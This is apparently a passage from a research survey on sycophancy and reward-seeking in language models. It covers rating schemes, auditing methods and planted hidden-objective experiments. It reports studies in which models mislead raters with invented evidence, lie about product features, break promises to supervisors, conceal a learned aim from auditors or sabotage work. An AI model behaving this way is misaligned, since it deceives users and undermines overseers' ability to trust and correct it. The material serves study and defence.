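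There are two ways to build such a process, and Everitt and colleagues identify a different weakness in each. The agent can treat feedback as evidence about what the user wants, but then the designer has to specify in advance how those wants produce feedback. If the designer assumes that feedback is sincere and sensible, the agent will misread a user it has manipulated. Alternatively, the agent can predict the feedback it would have received under a safe default policy. This requires users to respond to events by the same rules under the default policy as they do in reality. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy.

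Both approaches require developers to make many decisions before training begins. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to push it towards goals that are easier to achieve. A company that keeps revising its reward signals in response to user reactions faces this risk.

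## Finding a rater the model has not influenced

Decoupling does not stop a reply from persuading the person who rates it, so the developer also needs a rater who will judge the reply correctly anyway. For a conversational assistant, the rater could be someone outside the conversation, the same user after the consequences have appeared, someone who can see facts that the user can't, or an automated judge. Each blocks only some kinds of influence.

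### What users' own ratings record

Users' own ratings cost the least, and two studies from 2026 give some idea of what users rate highly. The version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* published in *Science* in March reports three randomized experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from an online forum whose members had blamed the person who posted it. Without being told of this verdict, each participant read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticized the poster's behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

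| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more inclined to use the assistant again. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Participants who thought it came from an AI rated it lower, but the reply affected their view of the conflict just as much.

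The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the replies did change what people believed. But the change in belief may not have caused the higher ratings. People may like agreement, and a rater whose beliefs had not changed would then give the same score. The experiments measured beliefs and ratings only after the reply, so they cannot separate the two explanations. They also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference in beliefs could therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves.

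The other study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used an AI classifier to look for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. A conversation had this potential if it could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

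To study ratings, they took a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had already happened, ratings were still above average if users had adopted a false belief, but well below average if they had acted against their values or taken on a judgement that was not their own. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

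This pattern would appear if the assistant had changed its raters' beliefs, since someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory has no reason to give a low rating to the assistant that confirmed it. It could also appear if users already believed the theory and wanted support for it. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of other replies Claude might have given, so they could not tell which explanation was right. The method also partly explains the low ratings, because the classifier often identified those cases by the user's regret.

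The choice of remedy depends on whether the model changed its raters' preferences. If it did, that would point to a channel failure, which a different rater or a later rating could help repair. Stable preferences would point to an objective failure instead. The before-and-after check described in the previous section would help distinguish the two.

### Raters outside the conversation

An outside rater has not spent an hour with the assistant and has no stake in the user's plans. Outside ratings therefore block influence that builds up during a conversation, such as gratitude towards the assistant. They cost more than thumbs-up clicks and require someone to read private conversations. The rater also sees only the user's side of a quarrel and knows little about the user's circumstances.

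A single reply can influence even an outsider who has no history with the assistant and nothing at stake. In the *Science* experiments, people who imagined a conflict changed their views more than people who discussed one of their own. The experiments differed in other ways, so this does not show that outsiders are easier to sway.

The forum's members, by contrast, had reached their verdicts without seeing an AI reply. A company could copy this by asking outside raters who was in the wrong before showing them the assistant's answer. This takes little extra time, but it works only for questions that raters can answer on their own.

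Harder questions need more time than raters usually have. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model trains on the kind of feedback that hurried raters give. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a coding model of the same size wrote programs. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after this training.

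The researchers trained the question-answering model with either of two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, a pilot study found that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in a set that averaged 34 tests.

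| Training reward | Change in raters' approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

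Correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. The wrong outputs had become more convincing, which is a channel failure.

Raters remained careful, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The trained question-answering models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, so raters had to rely on tests. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the rater rejected it because it failed the first test they tried.

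Wen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models on a perfect reward, based on the answer key for the questions and every test for the programs. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less than before. The flawed reward was therefore largely responsible for the misleading outputs. On the questions, the perfect reward gave the models no incentive to argue well, and raters often answered that they were unsure.

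The researchers consider a perfect reward too costly for large-scale training, because it relied on three to five people working without a time limit to establish the correct answer to each question. Giving raters more time may not be enough either. The people whose judgements trained the first reward model in the table had no time limit, yet acceptance of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. Some of that increase could come from the reward model's errors.

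The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code.

### Ratings after the consequences

Someone who rates advice right after receiving it has to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters the outcome before they rate the advice. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses an AI model to simulate what the user does next and what happens as a result. The simulation of outcomes must not use the assistant's claims as evidence. If the assistant says a television has a feature it lacks, the simulated television should still lack it.

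Liang and colleagues calculate how much a rater could still miss. They assume that each step after the conversation brings the user a reward between r_min and r_max, and that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. If the rater sees consequences up to step N, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

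With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is about 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. The possible error therefore shrinks quickly if distant consequences count for little and the rater judges the visible ones correctly. An assistant that changes what the user wants could violate the second condition.

#### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the simulated user had to ask about them. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the feature the user needed. Otherwise it scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the user paid. Buying nothing scored 0. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the user. It compared conversations either straight after deciding whether to buy or after learning whether the product was suitable.

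Training on immediate feedback led the assistant to claim that products had features they lacked. For one version of the assistant, average satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase score was −0.71, so users would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and the purchase score was 0.18. The purchase score was still 0.12 when the assistant's own model, which is much smaller, simulated the outcomes, so the simulation did not have to be very accurate.

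The researchers then tested two trained assistants on 200 people. Participants asked about products, read answers that one of the assistants had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. After rating the service, buyers learned whether the product met their needs. Participants then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Result | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
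|---|---|---|
| Rating after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost identical, although one had misled people far more often. The second ratings clearly identified the better assistant. This is good evidence that people judge such advice more accurately once they know the outcome. However, both assistants had been trained on AI-generated feedback, so the study did not test training on real people's delayed ratings.

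The benefit of learning not to lie about televisions also carried over only weakly to sycophancy. On a benchmark of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the untrained model scored 0.685. Immediate feedback raised this to 0.700, and hindsight feedback lowered it to 0.667.

#### Where hindsight fails

Real consequences can take months to appear, and many users will never return to rate the advice. Luck may also affect the outcome more than the advice does. Simulation avoids the wait, but the end of a marriage is much harder to simulate than the features of a television. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

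Users never see some harms. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not lower their second rating of an assistant for talking them out of a good purchase. Similarly, a person persuaded by an assistant not to apologize to a friend never finds out how the friend would have responded.

The model's influence can also last. Most of the users whom Sharma and colleagues found acting on false beliefs still held those beliefs in the transcripts, so asking them again a month later might produce another thumbs-up. Training on real outcomes restores the incentive MONA removes, because the assistant can gain from steps that shape later events.

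### Raters who can see what the user cannot

A rater with the tool records would immediately notice the invented bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Better-informed ratings therefore block influence that relies on hiding facts, and raters can give them before the user discovers that a trip was never booked.

These ratings cost more because raters need time to read the records and enough knowledge to understand them. The records may also contain private emails or account details. The records should come directly from the software, because an assistant can also misreport its actions in a summary for the rater.

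Giving raters more information reduces the opportunity to mislead them but doesn't remove it. The programming raters in Wen and colleagues' study could read and run all the code, but the trained model's mistakes were more often of a kind that the raters' tests missed. A developer can measure this problem by keeping some checks out of training. In that study, tests not used in training showed that a program could satisfy its rater and still be mostly wrong.

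Records help little when no fact is in dispute. A rater with a complete history of someone's messages to a partner would still have to decide whether the assistant was right to encourage a break-up.

### Automated judges

An automated judge costs less than a person, can check tool records for every conversation, and can rate private conversations without anyone reading them. It feels no gratitude towards the assistant, but persuasive writing can still mislead it, as the tests of AI judges described earlier showed.

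The shopping experiment suggests that a judge's information matters more than whether it is human. The same model supplied both kinds of feedback, but its choices trained a useful assistant only when it was given the outcome. When it judged conversations before the outcome, its choices trained an assistant that lied. An automated judge given only what the user sees can therefore make the same mistakes as the user.

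A judge trained on human preferences may reproduce those preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial conversations that tended to draw out disempowering replies. When they picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, the share of picked replies that were disempowering hardly changed. Users' ratings seemed to favour such replies and the reward model did not, but training with this reward model would probably not have removed them.

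The AI grader that identified disempowering replies sometimes classified two replies with identical advice differently because only one included a phrase such as "but you know best". If a developer used this grader as a reward, the assistant could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice. Williams and colleagues tried having a judge screen conversations before training instead of scoring them, but screening relies on the same ability to spot bad replies.

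The table compares the human options. An automated judge has roughly the same strengths as a person with the same information, plus weaknesses a model can exploit repeatedly.

| How the model raised its rating | Does an outside reader block it? | Does a later rating from the user block it? | Does an outsider with records and facts block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned the user's gratitude or attachment | Yes | Only if the feeling fades | Yes |
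| Made a false but convincing argument | Only if the rater already knows better | If the outcome exposes the error | If the facts contradict the argument |
| Hid a failure | No | Once the user discovers it | Yes |
| Changed what the user wants | Yes, but the outsider's values may differ from the user's | No | Yes, with the same problem |

For factual questions and tasks that use tools, an outsider with good records is usually the best choice. The case in the last row is harder, because the company has to decide which version of the user should count.

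### Why there may be no neutral rater

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's rating depends on both the action being rated and the person's preferences, beliefs or emotions, which the AI system's actions can change.

In their main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. The table gives the total score for showing him conspiracy theories at every step. Never showing him any would score 0 if he rates inaction at 0.

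| Steps | Bob rates each step as it happens | Bob's original preferences rate every step | Bob's final preferences rate every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

If the system maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them, influencing him becomes worthwhile from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who can move from one state to another but not back. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average rating can be higher afterward than it could ever be before.

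Waiting until the end makes the problem worse, because Bob's final preferences favour conspiracy theories even after a single step. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human comparisons resembles this case, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. Delayed ratings also reflect the person's later preferences, so they correct mistaken predictions but not changes in what the person wants.

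#### Using the original preferences

Bob's original preferences give the answer most people would want, but only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, a system that followed his original preferences would have kept showing him conspiracy theories, and would have drawn him back in if he later lost interest. Asking him for new preferences from time to time might not help, because by then he could be asking for more conspiracy theories.

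Serving someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. In another example, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. Derek then hates the life and rates every further step −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

#### Eight ways to decide whose ratings count

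Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment that differ in how they use a person's changing preferences. The middle column below shows each notion translated into a way of rating an assistant.

| Notion | Roughly equivalent rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user rates each reply, and training maximizes the total | Rewards influence that makes the user easier to please |
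| Final reward | The user rates everything at the end | Ignores any objections the user had before the change |
| Initial reward | Preferences from before the first conversation | Can lock those preferences in, or make the later user miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The ratings the user would have given without the assistant | Ignores improvements that the assistant helped to bring about, and can still reward bad influence |
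| Constrained real-time reward | The user rates each reply, but the assistant may not alter how the user's preferences develop | May leave the assistant unable to do anything useful |
| Myopic reward | Each reply counts only for its own immediate rating | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| Privileged reward | A standard that someone has chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it, and following it can still change the user's preferences for the worse |
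| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the user must find the assistant at least as good as no assistant | May permit only inaction |

Every notion either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical in some situations. The uninfluenced rating is closest to the natural shifts reward and has the same weakness. Suppose an assistant teaches someone enough statistics to appreciate a correction they would once have disliked. They would have rated the correction lower without the assistant, although its influence did them good.

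Someone has to judge which changes are legitimate, because good and bad influence can produce the same numbers. If the system encouraged Bob to exercise instead, and he hated the first session but loved the rest, the numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy example. Most people would be glad that the system had persisted with exercise.

These results come from small invented examples, so they prove that each notion can fail but not how often. They are also less worrying when the model has changed only the user's beliefs about facts. The user with a cold wanted to recover both before and after the assistant recommended antibiotics. With the right information, that user would prefer the correction at either point, so a doctor's rating is a good substitute for an uninfluenced one.

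When the user's wants have changed too, a company could ask the user before the conversation and some time after it, ask an outsider, and train only on comparisons where all three answers agree. This is a rough version of unambiguous desirability and has a similar drawback. Disagreements would probably be most common in advice about relationships and lifestyle, so the company would have the least training data in one of the areas where Sharma and colleagues found the most disempowerment potential.

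## Auditing a model for a learned aim of pleasing raters

Better raters improve the next round of ratings, but they do not show what a model has already learned. In the earlier worked example, the version trained on doctors' choices corrected medical errors but still agreed with many false beliefs about tax. An audit tries to find out why. To support a diagnosis of goal failure, it has to establish three things:

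1. The model represents what raters favour as something separate from what is true or useful.
2. That representation drives the model's behaviour, so changing it changes the answers.
3. It does so in situations where the feedback never rewarded the behaviour.

The first point proves little on its own, because a model that has read about AI training probably represents what raters like, just as it represents tax law, and may not use that information. The third point distinguishes a goal failure from an objective failure, in which the model learned the behaviour from the ratings themselves.

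### A habit of agreeing or an aim of gaining approval

A model that aims to gain approval does whatever it expects raters to reward. Since that is often agreement, it behaves like a model that agrees with users out of habit until it comes to believe that raters reward something else. It then changes its behavior, while the habitual model keeps agreeing.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) use this difference to test how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The test has four steps.

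1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another party, such as the developer's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt works less well because models sometimes recognize the prompt as a test. The second party matters because a model that learned only that graders reward a certain coding style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake.

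Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish the job only by breaking the promise. One copy of a late checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and it broke the promise 87% of the time. A copy that had learned the opposite preferences broke it 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. If the model simply had a habit of breaking promises, both copies would have done so at similar rates.

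An auditor could adapt the test to sycophancy by using questions that the user is wrong about. The table shows what each kind of model would do in the simplest case.

| What drives the model | Raters reward correction, users want agreement | Raters reward agreement, users want correction |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of agreeing | Agrees | Agrees |
| An aim of gaining raters' approval | Corrects | Agrees |
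| An aim of giving users what they want | Agrees | Corrects |
| An aim of being accurate | Corrects | Corrects |

Where users are themselves the raters, the documents would have to distinguish what users reward with a thumbs-up from what they want on reflection.

The method was least reliable in the case closest to sycophancy. To test it, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, each to please a different target (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), and checked whether the method identified that target. It did for the grader and the leadership, but on three of four sets of tasks the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect that this training was too weak to overcome the original model's bias towards the grader. The user-trained version had moved towards users compared with the original model, so an auditor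 should look at changes between checkpoints as well as absolute results.

A negative result is also hard to interpret. If a new model shows no difference between the copies, it may not have the aim of pleasing raters, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. The test doesn't show why a model seeks approval either. A model might value approval for its own sake, or it might please its overseers now to accomplish something else later, as *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes.

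### Directions inside the model

Behavioural tests can show that beliefs about raters matter, but not where in the model they have their effect. At each layer, a language model encodes the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. A direction is a pattern in these numbers. The simplest way to find one for sycophancy is to subtract two averages:

w = average activations in sycophantic replies − average activations in other replies

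The auditor scores a new reply by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in w and adding up the results. The auditor steers the model by replacing its activations h with h + αw while the model writes. A positive α should make the model more sycophantic and a negative α less so.

The result depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose one activation is 1 when the reply agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when the user is wrong and 0 otherwise.

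| Reply | Activations | Score if the comparison group has only corrections | Score if it also has justified agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a user who is wrong | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Agrees with a user who is right | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Corrects a user who is wrong | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |

When the comparison set contains only corrections, w is (1, 0), which detects any agreement. Adding examples of justified agreement to the set changes w to (0.5, 0.5), which gives sycophantic replies the highest score.

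*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that, in a real model, a direction meant to capture sycophancy captured agreement in general. The model was sycophantic 93% of the time when the prompt was casual and 5% when it was neutral. Steering against the direction reduced justified agreement on hard facts by 3% with casual prompts and 30% with neutral ones, so an auditor who tested only casual prompts would have missed most of this side effect.

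#### Are agreement and praise the same thing inside a model?

Researchers can distinguish the different kinds of agreement by choosing examples carefully. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used sums and simple facts that the model could answer correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply praised the user, then found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise.

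In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, so the model encodes a difference between the two even when the replies look alike. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

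Steering gave similar results. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the most affected other behaviour changed by 1.0. Steering was less selective in a smaller Llama model, where steering with the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. When Vennemeyer and colleagues removed each behaviour's directions from the activations, that behaviour became undetectable in later layers, but the other two remained detectable.

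An audit that measures unjustified agreement may therefore miss flattery. Even the praise direction may not cover most flattery, because Vennemeyer and colleagues studied praise of the user, such as "You are fantastic", whereas *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise is about the quality of the user's work.

Other evidence points to some shared structure. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that several modes of sycophancy share a common axis and differ along other dimensions. The two studies compared different behaviours, so both could be right. *Gotta Catch them all* also found that a model's text can be a poor guide to its internal state. The model's ordinary replies read most like strategic ingratiation 54% of the time, but its activations were closest to a conflict-avoidant mode 85% of the time.

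#### What steering can prove

Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not that it normally does. In their main experiment, Vennemeyer and colleagues could only steer the model towards sycophancy, because the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims. To explain sycophancy in a model that already shows it, an auditor also needs to suppress the direction and see whether the sycophancy goes away.

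Even then, other directions might work as well. Persona vectors are directions for character traits. Vennemeyer and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues (2025) with automating their use to monitor and control sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, without any examples of sycophancy. The best role vectors reduced a measure of sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in one model and 98% as much in another, although they pointed in quite different directions from the purpose-built vectors. Making a model more sceptical can evidently reduce its sycophancy whether or not a lack of scepticism caused it.

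Moskvoretskii and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that persona vectors largely form before fine-tuning starts. Finding a sycophancy vector therefore does not show that ratings taught the model to please anyone. The auditor has to compare checkpoints to see whether training increased the vector's influence.

### Probes and readable features

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a reply is sycophantic. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but they can detect information that the model never uses.

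A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. It rewrites each list of activations as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero, so only a few features account for any piece of text. An auditor looks at the passages that most activate a feature and guesses what it represents.

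O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, combined the two tools by training a probe on SAE features and tracing its largest weights back to the roughly 3% of neurons that best predicted sycophancy. They then retrained only those neurons, with results covered in the next section. A probe trained directly on the activations gave its largest weights to very different neurons, so auditors can't assume that a probe that predicts sycophancy well has found its source. The SAE probe's accuracy is also unclear, because the paper reports 93–100% in one passage and 80% in another.

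An auditor may be able to interpret a feature without being able to predict what steering with it will do. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* examined a direction separating automated graders from human ones. The human side was associated with words such as "thoughtful" and "warmly", and the automated side with code formatting and computers. These associations looked reasonable, but the researchers doubted that they would have helped anyone predict how steering changed the model's personality.

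Some of the best evidence about production models comes from Anthropic's system cards, its reports on new models, which Højmark and colleagues summarize. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including ones where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. These findings support the first two points an audit has to establish. They do not establish the third, because they come from training, where pleasing the grader earns a reward. They also concern graders in general rather than flattery specifically.

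### The blind auditing game

Auditors of a real model have no known answer to check their findings against, so researchers test auditing methods on models in which they have planted flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the aim of exploiting its reward model's known biases and hiding that it was doing so, which is close to the aim of pleasing raters. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

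Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and describe it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

1. The model trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models favour chocolate in recipes, film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places.
2. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of the biases. Marks and colleagues used imitation and reinforcement learning, while the replication used direct preference optimization on pairs of high- and low-scoring replies. Both held back five biases, so training never rewarded the model for exploiting these.
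3. A last round of training taught it to conceal the aim, using conversations in which another AI model tried to make it confess.

The five held-back biases test the third point an audit has to establish. Separate learned habits would not lead a model to exploit them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the second stage made their model exploit these biases more often too. The model had apparently learned something like "do what reward models favour" and applied it to preferences it had only seen described in text. When they trained a model only to imitate high-scoring replies, the aim carried over less well.

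*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. Four teams are too few to show which methods work best, and people can't replay the game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore reports results from AI agents that played it many times, using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas and found the aim 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. These figures may be optimistic, because the researchers also used the game to develop the agents.

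Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, were key to winning. The company in the worked example could use semantic search to look for training conversations about tax in which the user was wrong. Finding almost none would suggest a goal failure, while finding many in which raters preferred the reply that agreed with the user would suggest that the ratings caused the problem. But a search can also miss the cause. It probably would have with OLMo 3, whose preference data taught the model sycophancy even though almost none of the data showed it.

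The replication shows how much an audit's success can depend on details of training. A model that hides its aim when it speaks as the assistant may reveal it when asked to write the user's next message, or to continue a passage that describes the assistant in the third person. Marks and colleagues obtained information about the biases in 1.2% of samples with the first technique and 11.4% with the second. On the replicated model, both techniques stopped working after the concealment training.

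Sheshadri and colleagues then tried a ready-made SAE. One of the 20 features most active at the token marking the assistant's turn was also active where the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or adding a decimal place, and on the documents describing the biases. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms, so an auditor who did not know the answer might have ignored it. The researchers did not test whether it would have helped a team.

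*When are concealment features learned*, a later analysis of the replicated model, builds on a comparison of 3,573 pairs of replies. That comparison found 43 features that were more active when the model concealed its aim than when it confessed. At least one of these features was absent from the original model, so it seems to have emerged during training. But another was linked to stock phrases that assistants use to describe themselves, so it may reflect the wording of a denial rather than the decision to hide something.

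### Which tools find a planted aim

AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or deferring to them when they are wrong. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An attempt succeeded if any of its guesses was right.

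| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| The same, but the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The same, but the target must begin its reply with given words | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

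In AuditBench, tools for examining a model's internals helped with some target models and hurt with others, so its results support a smaller role for these tools than those of the replayed auditing game. The difference may be because Marks and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the documents that had planted the aim, while AuditBench used a ready-made one.

Flattery was easy to find because the models flattered people in ordinary conversation. Deference was harder to find, and the agent identified it in 17 of 64 attempts with chat alone, but in 41 of 64 when it could read Petri's summaries. Petri's conversations last several turns, which gives the target more chances to yield to a user. An auditor looking for sycophancy should therefore use long conversations, even if a tool like Petri does poorly on average.

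How researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tools. The agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on average when the model had learned its behaviour from documents and had only light concealment training, but 22.2% of the time when the model had learned from example conversations and had stronger concealment training. A natural aim of pleasing raters might be even harder to find. AuditBench notes that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas an aim that develops over a full training run may be more diffuse. But a natural aim may also come without any concealment training.

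### False alarms

The same study shows how auditing tools can mislead. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they did not have, and the agent then wasted time investigating these. In another case, Petri's summaries correctly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the agent misread this as sycophancy.

Behavioural benchmarks can raise false alarms too. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) re-examined SycEval, the pushback benchmark that Yang and colleagues used. In SycEval, models gave in more often when the user objected before the model answered than when the user objected afterwards. But the two kinds of objection also differed in whether they named a specific wrong answer, and naming one raised the rate of giving in by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both kinds named an answer, the effect of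 timing reversed in three of the five model conditions tested. An internal direction built from such prompts might have the same flaw, detecting the mention of a wrong answer instead of the model's willingness to please.

Control models help measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an experienced auditor two hours to judge five Claude models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor used about 2,100 test conversations per model and classified all five correctly. The two harmless models still showed some warning signs, including a clearly false report that one of them wrote when asked to monitor another system.

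The automated part of that audit identified only one of the three saboteurs. Conversations with the other two contained clear evidence, including statements of intent to sabotage, but the averages and the overall summary didn't reflect it. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A model that panders only to certain users, like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment, could escape notice in the same way.

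### What a clean audit is worth

An invented example shows how much an audit should change an auditor's mind. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has learned to please its raters, and that the audit wrongly flags 10% of models that have not. The table uses AuditBench's highest and lowest average success rates.

| Chance of detecting the aim if it exists | Chance that it exists after a clean audit | Chance that it exists after a positive audit |
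|---|---|---|
| 51.3% | 12% | 56% |
| 22.2% | 18% | 36% |

With the weaker audit, a clean result barely changes the estimated chance that the model has learned this aim, and a positive result is more likely to be wrong than right. The real false-alarm rate is unknown. AuditBench does not measure it, because every target had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

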